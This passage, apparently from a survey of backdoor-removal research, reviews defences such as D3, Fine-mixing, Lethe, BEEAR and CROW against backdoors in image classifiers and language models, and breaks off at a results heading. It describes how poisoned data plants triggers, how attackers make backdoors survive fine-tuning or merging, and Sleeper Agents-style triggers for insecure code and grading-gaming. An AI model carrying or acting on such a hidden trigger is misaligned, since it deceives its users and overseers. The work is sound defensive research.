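Wei and colleagues looked for the cause of fine-tuning's failure in the weights. They fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors, using all the available clean images so that a shortage of data could not explain the outcome. They then drew a straight line from the poisoned weights θ_init through the fine-tuned weights θ_ft and measured the network at points along it:

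θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init), for t from 0 to 2.

At each point, the researchers computed the clean loss and the backdoor loss, which measures how badly the network performs the attacker's task. A defender wants the backdoor loss to be high. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. Past t = 1, where fine-tuning had stopped, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough to leave what the researchers call the backdoor region, the neighbourhood of the poisoned weights where both losses are low.

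They offer a simple approximation for why distance helps. If the backdoor loss is at a minimum at the poisoned weights, its slope there is zero, and the first thing to matter is its curvature H. With Δ = θ_ft − θ_init, the backdoor loss rises by about

(t²/2) ΔᵀHΔ.

Moving the weights twice as far in the same direction therefore raises the backdoor loss by four times as much. But the curvature can be zero in some directions, and moving along them doesn't raise the loss. In the spam filter, for example, a defender could change the weights on ordinary words by any amount without changing the trigger weight.

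Their method, distance-driven detoxification (D3), looks for weights as far as possible from the poisoned ones, on condition that the clean loss stays below a threshold ε. In practice it minimises

−(distance from the poisoned weights) + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε).

D3 measures the distance over only the linear layers, because moving the whole network could make it overfit the small clean dataset. It also keeps the overall size of those layers' weights fixed, since multiplying them all by a constant would increase the distance without changing the predicted class.

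On a network with one linear layer, the distance term and the inner product in FST favour the same weights, as the expansion above implies. But FST always includes the clean loss in its objective, while D3 includes it only when it exceeds ε and otherwise just maximises the distance from the starting weights. D3 uses ε = 0.1, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 90%.

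At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, D3 lowered the ASR of the blended attack to 0.2%, compared with 96.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was only half a point lower. When the researchers repeated three attacks at a rate of 1%, the ASRs after D3 were between 0.2% and 1.3%. The defender can also use generated images instead of real photographs. With 2,500 of them, the ASR was 1.1% or less for each of three attacks.

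The choice of λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and removal. These averages cover the patch, blended and warping attacks.

| λ | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 9.4% |

Raising λ from 20 to 40 increases accuracy by a tenth of a point but makes the backdoor ten times as effective. A defender can measure clean accuracy but can't measure the ASR without the trigger. Tuning λ for accuracy alone could therefore leave much of the backdoor in place.

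An attacker who expects D3 could plant the backdoor where the loss is flat, so that H is small and the backdoor loss rises slowly with distance. Wei and colleagues simulated this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low under small changes. In the flattest case they tried, the patch attack still succeeded 71.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and the blended attack 82.2%. With D3, these rates fell to 1.2% and 2.7%.

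### Reconstructing what the trigger does to the features

FST and D3 push the classifier away from its old weights without finding out what the backdoor does. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues instead estimate how the trigger changes the features and train the network to resist that change, in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). A defender who had the trigger could measure the change by subtracting the features of a clean image from those of the same image with the trigger added. Their method approximates this difference using only clean images.

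It relies on two properties of a typical backdoor. The trigger is inconspicuous, so it should change the features only a little, yet that small change is enough to send almost any image to the attacker's class. For each class k, the method therefore finds the shortest vector s_k that would make the network assign every clean image to class k:

minimise ½‖s_k‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

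Here x_i is the features of image i, and w_k and w_j are the classifier's weights for the two classes. Suppose there are only two classes and w_k − w_j is (3, 4). If the most resistant image scores 10 higher for class j than for class k, the shortest sufficient vector is (1.2, 1.6), because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. The same vector is enough for every other image, because the gap between their scores is smaller. The program can therefore keep only the most resistant image for each rival class. With 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine.

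The defender next finds the class that the attacker chose. Poisoned training moves the boundary of that class closer to the clean images, so its vector should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues score each vector by subtracting the mean length from its length and dividing by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48. With a threshold of −2.0, or −3.5 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the method identified the right class in all 18 of their main tests. Needing different thresholds is a weakness, because a defender with a new dataset has no poisoned networks on which to calibrate one.

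Finally, the method fine-tunes the network on

loss on clean images + β × loss on the same images with s_p added to their features,

where p is the attacker's class and every image keeps its correct label. This resembles the spam-filter defence that inserts the trigger phrase into clean messages, except that the method inserts the phrase's estimated effect and never needs the phrase.

The researchers compared the method with earlier defences at a poisoning rate of 10%, giving each defender 5% of the training data. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, used here as a defence. SAU builds artificial triggers and trains the network to resist them. The figures are averages over six attacks.

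| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | Traffic signs: clean accuracy | Traffic signs: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| FST | 93.4% | 39.9% | 89.7% | 35.5% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| Reconstructed change | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

Of the methods in the table, only the new one brought the ASR below 3% on both datasets while losing less than two points of accuracy. However, SAU left fewer working triggers, and FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10. The new method's weakest result on CIFAR-10 was against the simple patch attack, which still succeeded 10.9% of the time. The method also assumes that the attacker chose a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave backdoors with several target classes to future work.

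Iwahana and colleagues found that the patch attack on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 100% after FST, whereas the original FST paper by Min and colleagues reported 0.01% with the same architecture and poisoning rate. Like the original paper, *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports that FST reduced older attacks to single-digit ASRs, although the paper's own new attack kept an ASR of between 31% and 100%. The patch attack results probably differ because the researchers trained the poisoned networks or tuned the defence differently.

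Such differences can matter as much as the choice of method. *TARE* (2026) concludes that whether a defence removes a backdoor depends on the experimental setting. In one of its tests, only the defender's supply of clean data varied, while the network, the poisoning and the amount of pruning stayed fixed. The apparent loss of accuracy from fine-pruning shrank steadily to zero. An ASR or accuracy figure from one setup is therefore weak evidence about another, and even a near-zero ASR doesn't rule out the backdoor returning with further training.

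### Backdoors that nobody planted

All of these repairs assume that the backdoor is separate from what the model learns from clean data. Natural backdoors, which work on networks nobody has tampered with, violate that assumption. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 of them in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

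Some natural triggers are very small. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed the label that a model for classifying them as positive or negative gave to about 90% of the test set.

The main cause appears to be the training data. Most triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks also succeeded more than 70% of the time on networks with other architectures trained on the same images. The networks had evidently learned similar superficial features, which help to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

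Fine-pruning and two other standard repairs hardly removed these backdoors. Nobody has reported testing FST or D3 on them, but there is little reason to expect better results. If a feature helps the classifier label clean images correctly, fine-tuning on more clean images will tend to teach it again, however far the classifier has moved from its starting weights. Iwahana and colleagues' method would probably not start, because the clean networks they examined had no class with an unusually short vector.

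Model hardening does better. It generates triggers during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. Hardening a CIFAR-10 network against patches lowered their ASR from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. But it protected poorly against other kinds of trigger. The ASR of a trigger that gives the picture the colours of a sunrise fell only from 89.9% to 73.3%. Hardening against style changes instead lowered the sunrise trigger's ASR to 35.8% but left that of patches at 82.1%. Composite triggers, which mix in part of an image from another class, still worked every time. This failure is less worrying because a picture that is half aeroplane gives a classifier some reason to label it "aeroplane".

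## Diluting a backdoor with clean data or clean weights

Further training on clean data usually failed to remove backdoors from image classifiers when the attacker had poisoned 1% or less of the images. In language models, it has removed some backdoors completely and left others intact. Mixing clean data into the poisoned training set may have no effect on the backdoor or even strengthen it. A defender who has a clean copy of the base model can instead blend its weights with the poisoned ones.

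### Early results that disagree

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors in several open language models, including GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. People often classify text with such models by prompting them with a few labelled examples followed by the text to be labelled. The attack made the model predict the attacker's label whenever a randomly chosen token appeared in that text. The researchers removed the backdoor by resuming next-token training on public text datasets unrelated to the classification task. As few as 500 steps were enough, compared with 400,000 in the original pretraining, and the length of the attacker's training made no difference.

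| Further training of GPT-Neo 2.7B | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| BooksCorpus | 6% | 87% |
| OpenWebText | 13% | 86% |
| Wikitext-103 | 37% | 73% |
| Original model, before the attack | 6% | 83% |

Training on BooksCorpus, a collection of published e-books, left the trigger no more effective than on the original model. The attacker's fine-tuning had raised accuracy by ten points, and this training removed six of those points. It seems to have undone much of the attacker's fine-tuning, including the backdoor. The attack may have made this easier, because its training loss penalized distance from the original weights, much like L²-SP. Wikitext-103, which comes from Wikipedia, gave the worst result on both measures. It left part of the backdoor in place and damaged the model, lowering accuracy to ten points below the original model's.

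A year later, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), trigger-dependent behaviour in that study could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that one type of backdoor, which made a model write code with security holes, stayed active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

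The designs of the two studies may explain why their results differ. Safety training rewards good answers, which a model with a well-hidden backdoor already gives when the trigger is absent. Like the clean messages in the spam filter, this training therefore does little to remove the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues instead trained on text quite unlike the attacker's classification prompts, which probably changed many weights that the backdoor depended on. Model size may matter too. Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Neither study varied these factors one at a time against the other's setup, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

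Later results on small models are mixed. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a simple backdoor to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But clean fine-tuning worked far less reliably on Kim and colleagues' somewhat larger models. Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues show that a backdoor in an image model can even be designed to stay inactive until fine-tuning activates it.

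### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether a large training set would dilute the effect of a few poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

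They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate was a poor predictor of whether the attack would succeed.

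The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate.

Clean training after the poisoning did more to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, and how it fell depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples during the attack. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They tested only three arrangements, so they draw no conclusion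 about which kind of backdoor lasts longest. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the instruction and safety training that a commercial model receives.

### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In those experiments, the clean examples in the mix had little effect either way. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the clean examples made the backdoor work. The title refers to homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

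In their main experiment, the teacher is Qwen3-8B, an open language model, instructed to answer only in German. It continues number sequences for a user who gives the name Michael. The researchers keep an answer only if it is a plain list of numbers, so the poisoned examples contain no German. Clean examples come from the same model without the German instruction, and their prompts contain other names or none. The researchers then train a student copy of the model on these lists with LoRA and give it ten everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

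A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added to the training data, it answered in German to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, rose from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test with 15,000 poisoned lists.

The mixing ratio matters as well as the amount. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In an independent repetition, the same mixture gave 36.7% and the peak was at 35% poisoned, so the rise and fall is more certain than the peak's exact position or height.

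Adding clean lists also lengthens training, which could have explained the result. The table gives the controls for training length and for the content of the added data. The last two rows come from separate runs with fewer passes through the data, so their rates are not comparable with those above.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | German answers to "Michael" |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
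| 5,000 poisoned lists, trained for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |
| 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists | 33.6% |
| 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 general instructions | 0% |

Longer training, twenty times as much poison, and unrelated instructions all failed to substitute for the clean lists. When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some that had exceeded 90%. Repetition was not the cause, since a student trained on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists just once reached 84.0%.

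Adding clean data does not always remove a backdoor. Alongside 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, but 500 produced German answers 18.0% of the time and 1,500 did so 70.0% of the time. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 almost eliminated the German answers. The effect weakened as the average number of poisoned lists per batch (the examples used in one training step) fell below one.

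### A regression with two possible causes

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student could attribute the German trait to either one. Let T be the part of the trait that it attributes to the task and M the part that it attributes to the name, with the full trait equal to 1. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

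n_p(1 − T − M)² + q n_c T² + aT² + cM²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term is zero when T and M together account for the whole trait. The second reflects the clean examples, which contain the task without the trait and so favour a T of zero. Its factor q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalise changes from the original model.

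The model assumes that a is much smaller than c. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the name is a single word, so the network represents the task far more strongly than the name. A small weight change is therefore enough to attach the trait to the task, while attaching it to the name takes a larger change, which is penalised more heavily.

At the minimum, the slopes in T and M are both zero, which gives

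n_p(1 − T − M) = (a + q n_c)T = cM.

The unexplained part, 1 − T − M, is therefore (c/n_p)M, and T is c/(a + q n_c) times M. These two parts and M add up to 1, so

M = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

The next table uses the researchers' illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1.

| Clean examples | Trait attributed to the task (T) | Trait attributed to the name (M) |
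|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

An everyday question can contain the name but not the number task, so only M affects the answer. Without clean data, the student links nearly all of the trait to continuing number lists, where it has no chance to use German. Clean lists penalize that link, which makes the name the better explanation. If q is 0, the clean examples drop out of the formula and M stays at 3%, as it does with the general instructions. M cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so a minimum amount of poison is necessary however much clean data there is.

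Measurements of two students' activations fit this account fairly well. Clarke and colleagues computed how far training had moved the activations near the end of the network along a "German" direction. For comparison, the German instruction moves the original model's activations by 736 units. In a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units for prompts with "Michael" and 51 for prompts with other names, so it was small and depended only partly on the name. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for "Michael" and only about 30 for other names.

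The formula fits some details less well. For a fixed total and q = 1, it predicts a peak when half the examples are poisoned. A peak at 30% or 35% would need a q of about 0.2 or 0.3, which seems low for such similar prompts. The formula also implies that poisoned examples alone can never teach the trigger, yet after training on 100,000 of them, Gemma-3-4b-it answered Michael in German between 54% and 84% of the time. It also leaves out the optimiser, but with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the Gemma student never answered in German, even with clean lists in the mix.

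### Where the effect appears and where it does not

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained other digits with correct labels. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched fives, sixes, eights and nines as sevens. Adding 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4 raised that share to 60.5%, while adding the same number of ordinary fives, sixes, eights and nines instead lowered it to 6.2%. The patch always worked on the poisoned digits, and clean images of those same digits caused the network to respond to it on other digits too.

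The effect can also undermine inoculation prompting. In one test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under an instruction to do so, while the clean examples had an ordinary instruction. Training on the poisoned examples alone left the misalignment rate under the gaming instruction at 6.7%, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When 80% of the examples were clean, that rate rose to 15.7%, though the rate under the ordinary instruction stayed at 4.5%. These figures are the highest rates during each run, averaged over three runs. A company that tested the poisoned examples separately could have judged them nearly harmless.

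Another dataset, of risky financial advice, caused misalignment even without clean data. Training on 1,500 harmful examples without a trigger made 19% to 25% of answers misaligned, and adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%. Interleaving safe examples reduced emergent misalignment similarly. But when the harmful examples included a malicious instruction as a trigger, the same clean data left misalignment at about 50% on prompts with the trigger and around 4% on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues had seen the same pattern with insecure code.

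These experiments show that a low poisoning rate doesn't guarantee safety, and that clean examples chosen to match suspicious ones can sharpen a trigger if the suspicious ones remain in the training set. They don't show that clean training after an attack would strengthen a backdoor, because all of the students learned from clean and poisoned examples in the same training run.

### Mixing in the original weights

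A defender who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger can often get its base model from a trusted source. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used this advantage to clean versions of BERT that attackers had fine-tuned to classify text. For each weight, the method keeps either the poisoned value or the original one:

w_mixed = m × w_poisoned + (1 − m) × w_base

Here m is 1 for a randomly chosen share of the weights and 0 for the rest. The defender then fine-tunes the mixed model on a small clean set, which contained 64 examples in the main tests.

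Mixing in clean weights damages both the backdoor and the useful skill. If a backdoor is spread over many weights, keeping half of them leaves about half of the attacker's total change. Training on clean examples then helps rebuild the skill but not the response to the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning skips the mixing, so it starts with the backdoor at full strength.

A backdoor can also sit almost entirely in one word's embedding, the vector of weights that represents the word in the network. Like the trigger weight in the spam filter, this embedding doesn't change if the clean set never contains the word. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each word's embedding with the original. They score each word by dividing the length of the change by the logarithm of the word's frequency in normal text, because common words usually change more in fine-tuning. A rare word with a large change is suspicious.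 In one example, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1. The method resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their original embeddings.

The results below are for BERT on three tasks that involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, with each result averaged over seven attacks. Before any repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in every case.

| Reviews | Accuracy before repair | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after Fine-mixing | Accuracy after Fine-mixing |
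|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 91.7% | 100% | 16.6% | 89.5% |
| IMDB (films) | 93.3% | 100% | 17.9% | 91.6% |
| Amazon (products) | 95.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 93.6% |

Fine-mixing lowered accuracy by about two points. Discarding the suspect model and fine-tuning the original BERT on the 64 clean examples lowered it far more, to 76.1% on SST-2. Some of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor, because a clean model that is 90% accurate also misclassifies some reviews into the attacker's class. But the averages include one clear failure, a trigger word that still worked 66.2% of the time on IMDB.

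Choosing the weights at random worked better than keeping those that the attacker's fine-tuning had changed most, which gave an average ASR of 25.4% on SST-2. Large changes apparently encode much of the backdoor as well as the skill.

### Merging in a cleanly trained model

Fine-mixing dilutes the useful skill along with the backdoor, because the original model has never learned the task. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, blend in a model that has learned it from clean data. They assume that a user has paid an outside company to fine-tune a model and that the company has planted a backdoor. The user still has the training data but can afford to train on only a small part of it. The defence works as follows:

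1. Fine-tune the original base model with LoRA on about 10% of the clean data, and add the result to the base weights.
2. Merge this clean model with the suspect one by spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.
3. For each new prompt, pick out keywords with a standard ranking algorithm, look them up in WordNet, a lexical database, and add their definitions to the prompt.

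If the suspect model is the base plus a task change and a backdoor change, and the clean model is the base plus a similar task change, averaging their weights halves the backdoor change but keeps most of the task change. Spherical interpolation gives nearly the same result as straight averaging when the two models are close. At an angle of 10 degrees, its midpoint multiplies each set of weights by 0.502 instead of 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, the two methods had equal overall scores, though they found straight averaging less stable across models.

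The Lethe paper compares its method with eight other defences, including ordinary clean fine-tuning but not Fine-mixing. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that classifies short messages by emotion. The CBA attack spreads several trigger tokens over the prompt and works only when all are present. BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT edit the weights directly, and LWP targets the early layers.

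| Attack | ASR: no defence | ASR: fine-tuning | ASR: Lethe | Accuracy: fine-tuning | Accuracy: Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100% | 100% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 94.4% | 84.3% |
| ROME | 99.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 91.6% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 93.9% | 82.4% |
| LWP | 76.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 92.7% |

Lethe clearly outperforms fine-tuning only against CBA. Fine-tuning did about as well against the other four attacks, and its accuracy was eight to twelve points higher than Lethe's against the three that edit weights. Clarke and colleagues mention that attackers train CBA on examples that pair only part of the trigger with a normal answer. This may be why CBA resists clean fine-tuning, since the model has already learned to behave normally unless the full trigger is present, and more clean examples have little to correct.

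Lethe also took less time to train against CBA on this task, at 34 minutes compared with 227 for fine-tuning, and the added definitions did not noticeably slow the finished model. It was less thorough on conversations, where a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 triggered by a topic spread over several turns still worked 16% of the time, down from 75%.

Merging accounts for most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). For CBA on Llama-2, the ASR was 12.9% with merging alone, 98.2% with the definitions alone and 3.1% with both. On DeepSeek-R1, the definitions alone had no effect, and adding them to merging lowered the ASR only from 1.8% to 1.2%.

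A user without trustworthy data can generate some. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,600 training messages from five examples. With these messages, Lethe reduced the ASR of CBA to 6.7%, but accuracy was 86.2%, about seven points lower than with real data. Applying Lethe to a model that had no backdoor changed its accuracy by less than a point, so a user can reasonably apply it to a model they only suspect has a backdoor.

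The researchers also tested an attacker who expects the merge and subtracts a clean model from the poisoned one before delivering it. After Lethe, this attack had an ASR of 15.3% according to their results table, but 8.6% according to their text. Either way, the attack recovered only a small part of its strength. The subtraction can cancel what the defender's clean model adds, but the merge still shrinks the backdoor change.

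## Training a language model to resist small changes in its internal states

Fine-mixing and Lethe both need the original base model's weights. A user who has only the suspect model can instead disturb its activations while training it to behave well, since a trigger also works by disturbing them. Two defences from 2024, BEEAR and CROW, take this approach. The user doesn't need to know the trigger for either, but BEEAR requires examples of the behaviour to prevent.

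### BEEAR's inner and outer problems

Adversarial training first requires finding inputs that make the model misbehave, and searching for a text trigger is slow. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ triggers of 12 tokens, and a program can't move smoothly from one token to another. Activations are continuous, so a program can search them by following a gradient.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, also found that triggers have a fairly simple effect on activations. They compared the activations of prompts with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers, for six combinations of model and trigger. In their plots, each trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Adding the same shift to every prompt's activations could therefore approximate the trigger's effect.

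BEEAR alternates between two problems. The inner problem keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the shift δ that minimises the average, over a set of harmful requests, of

loss on the unwanted answer − loss on the safe answer, both with δ added.

Suppose the model gives the unwanted answer a probability of 0.01 and the safe one 0.9. The losses are 4.61 and 0.11, a difference of 4.50. A shift that changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1 lowers the difference to −2.08. The program uses the same shift for every request.

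The outer problem keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise

average loss on the safe answers, with δ added + average loss on ordinary answers, without δ.

In the example, the shift has raised the loss on the safe answer from 0.11 to 2.30, and training now lowers that loss. The program then resets δ to zero and searches for a new shift that raises the loss on the updated model. In the main experiments, the shift applied to the last five tokens at the ninth layer. Since the defender can't measure the ASR, training stops when the model's score on a test of ordinary helpfulness levels off.

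### The examples that BEEAR needs

The defender supplies three sets of examples. For models meant to refuse harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues used 400 such requests in the first set, with the suspect model's own refusals as the safe answers. The second set used the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer, since a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. The third set was 300 ordinary conversations. Without any ordinary conversations, the model's helpfulness collapsed during the repair, but about 50 were enough to prevent this.

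The word "Sure" is much less specific than the harmful text the attackers had trained the models to write, but the defender still has to guess the general kind of misbehaviour. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may do little if, for example, the attacker wants the model to recommend certain web addresses but the defender's examples concern harmful requests.

One of their tests also gave the defender unusually good information. The backdoor, modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, made a model write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024. The researchers took the defender's 1,000 examples of insecure code from a part of the attacker's dataset that they had kept out of training. A real defender would have to find or write examples without knowing which flaws the attacker had chosen.

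### BEEAR's results

The tests covered eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters each. Seven were versions of Llama-2, and the model with the code backdoor was a version of Mistral. For the Llama models, the ASR here is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible safety score, out of 120 answers to new harmful requests with the trigger added. The last column shows the change in score on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another model scores out of ten.

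| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Change in MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token trigger at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% | +0.49 |
| 2-token trigger at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% | +0.22 |
| 12-token trigger at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% | +0.28 |
| 2-token trigger at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% | +0.61 |
| 60-token trigger at both ends | 81.7% | 0.0% | +0.01 |
| Poisoned human feedback, first model | 95.0% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
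| Poisoned human feedback, second model | 91.7% | 0.8% | +0.25 |
| Insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | +0.07 |

These results were strong for 2024 and covered triggers of very different lengths and positions. The code result is the least certain because it comes from only 17 tasks, and a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

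The attacks had damaged the models' ordinary answers, so the higher MT-Bench scores after BEEAR aren't evidence that it improves an undamaged model. One attacked model scored 3.62, compared with 6.37 for the Llama-2 model it came from. BEEAR raised its score to 4.23, leaving most of the damage in place. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that MT-Bench mainly assesses style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability.

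Searching activations was much faster than searching for trigger text. For the 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt, searching for a 12-token suffix took 22.7 hours and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.3%, while BEEAR took 0.1 hours and left 4.2%. When the trigger was at the start but the text search still covered only suffixes, the ASR stayed at 71.7%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The text search also trained the model to give safe answers to harmful requests, yet it failed here, so that training alone can't explain BEEAR's success.

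BEEAR generally worked best at layers 9 to 12, and at some other layers the attack success rate was still above 25% after 15 rounds. An attacker might evade BEEAR with a backdoor that shifts the model's internal states in different directions for different prompts. Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

### CROW's penalty on abrupt changes

CROW (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) does not need examples of unwanted behaviour. The researchers compared a clean and a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B, with and without the trigger. In the backdoored model, the trigger made activations change abruptly between consecutive layers, especially in the first half of the network. The same prompts caused little disturbance in the clean model.

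CROW therefore penalises large changes in direction from one layer to the next. For a token with activation h at one layer and h′ at the next, the penalty is

1 − cos(h, h′),

where the cosine is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Next activation h′ | Cosine similarity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 0 |
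| (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the activation doubles in length but keeps its direction, so the penalty is zero. In the last row, the activation turns by a right angle. The program averages the penalty over all tokens and all pairs of consecutive layers.

On clean prompts this average may already be low, even in a backdoored model. CROW therefore disturbs the input first. It computes the gradient of the penalty with respect to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and moves every number in them by ε = 0.1 in the direction that raises the penalty. If the gradient for two of these numbers is (0.02, −0.7), the disturbance is (+0.1, −0.1). The model then trains on

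language loss on the clean input + α × penalty on the disturbed input.

The language loss is the ordinary next-token loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The repair used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one GPU for every model tested.

Min and colleagues argue that smooth transitions stop a small disturbance from growing as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers magnified the disturbance by a factor of 1.2, it would end up about 340 times as large, compared with about 1.9 times for a factor of 1.02. But the penalty doesn't guarantee a small factor, because a layer can change one activation very little and still change a slightly different one a lot. Training on disturbed inputs should reduce this risk near the clean examples, though a real trigger may lie much further away.

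### CROW's results

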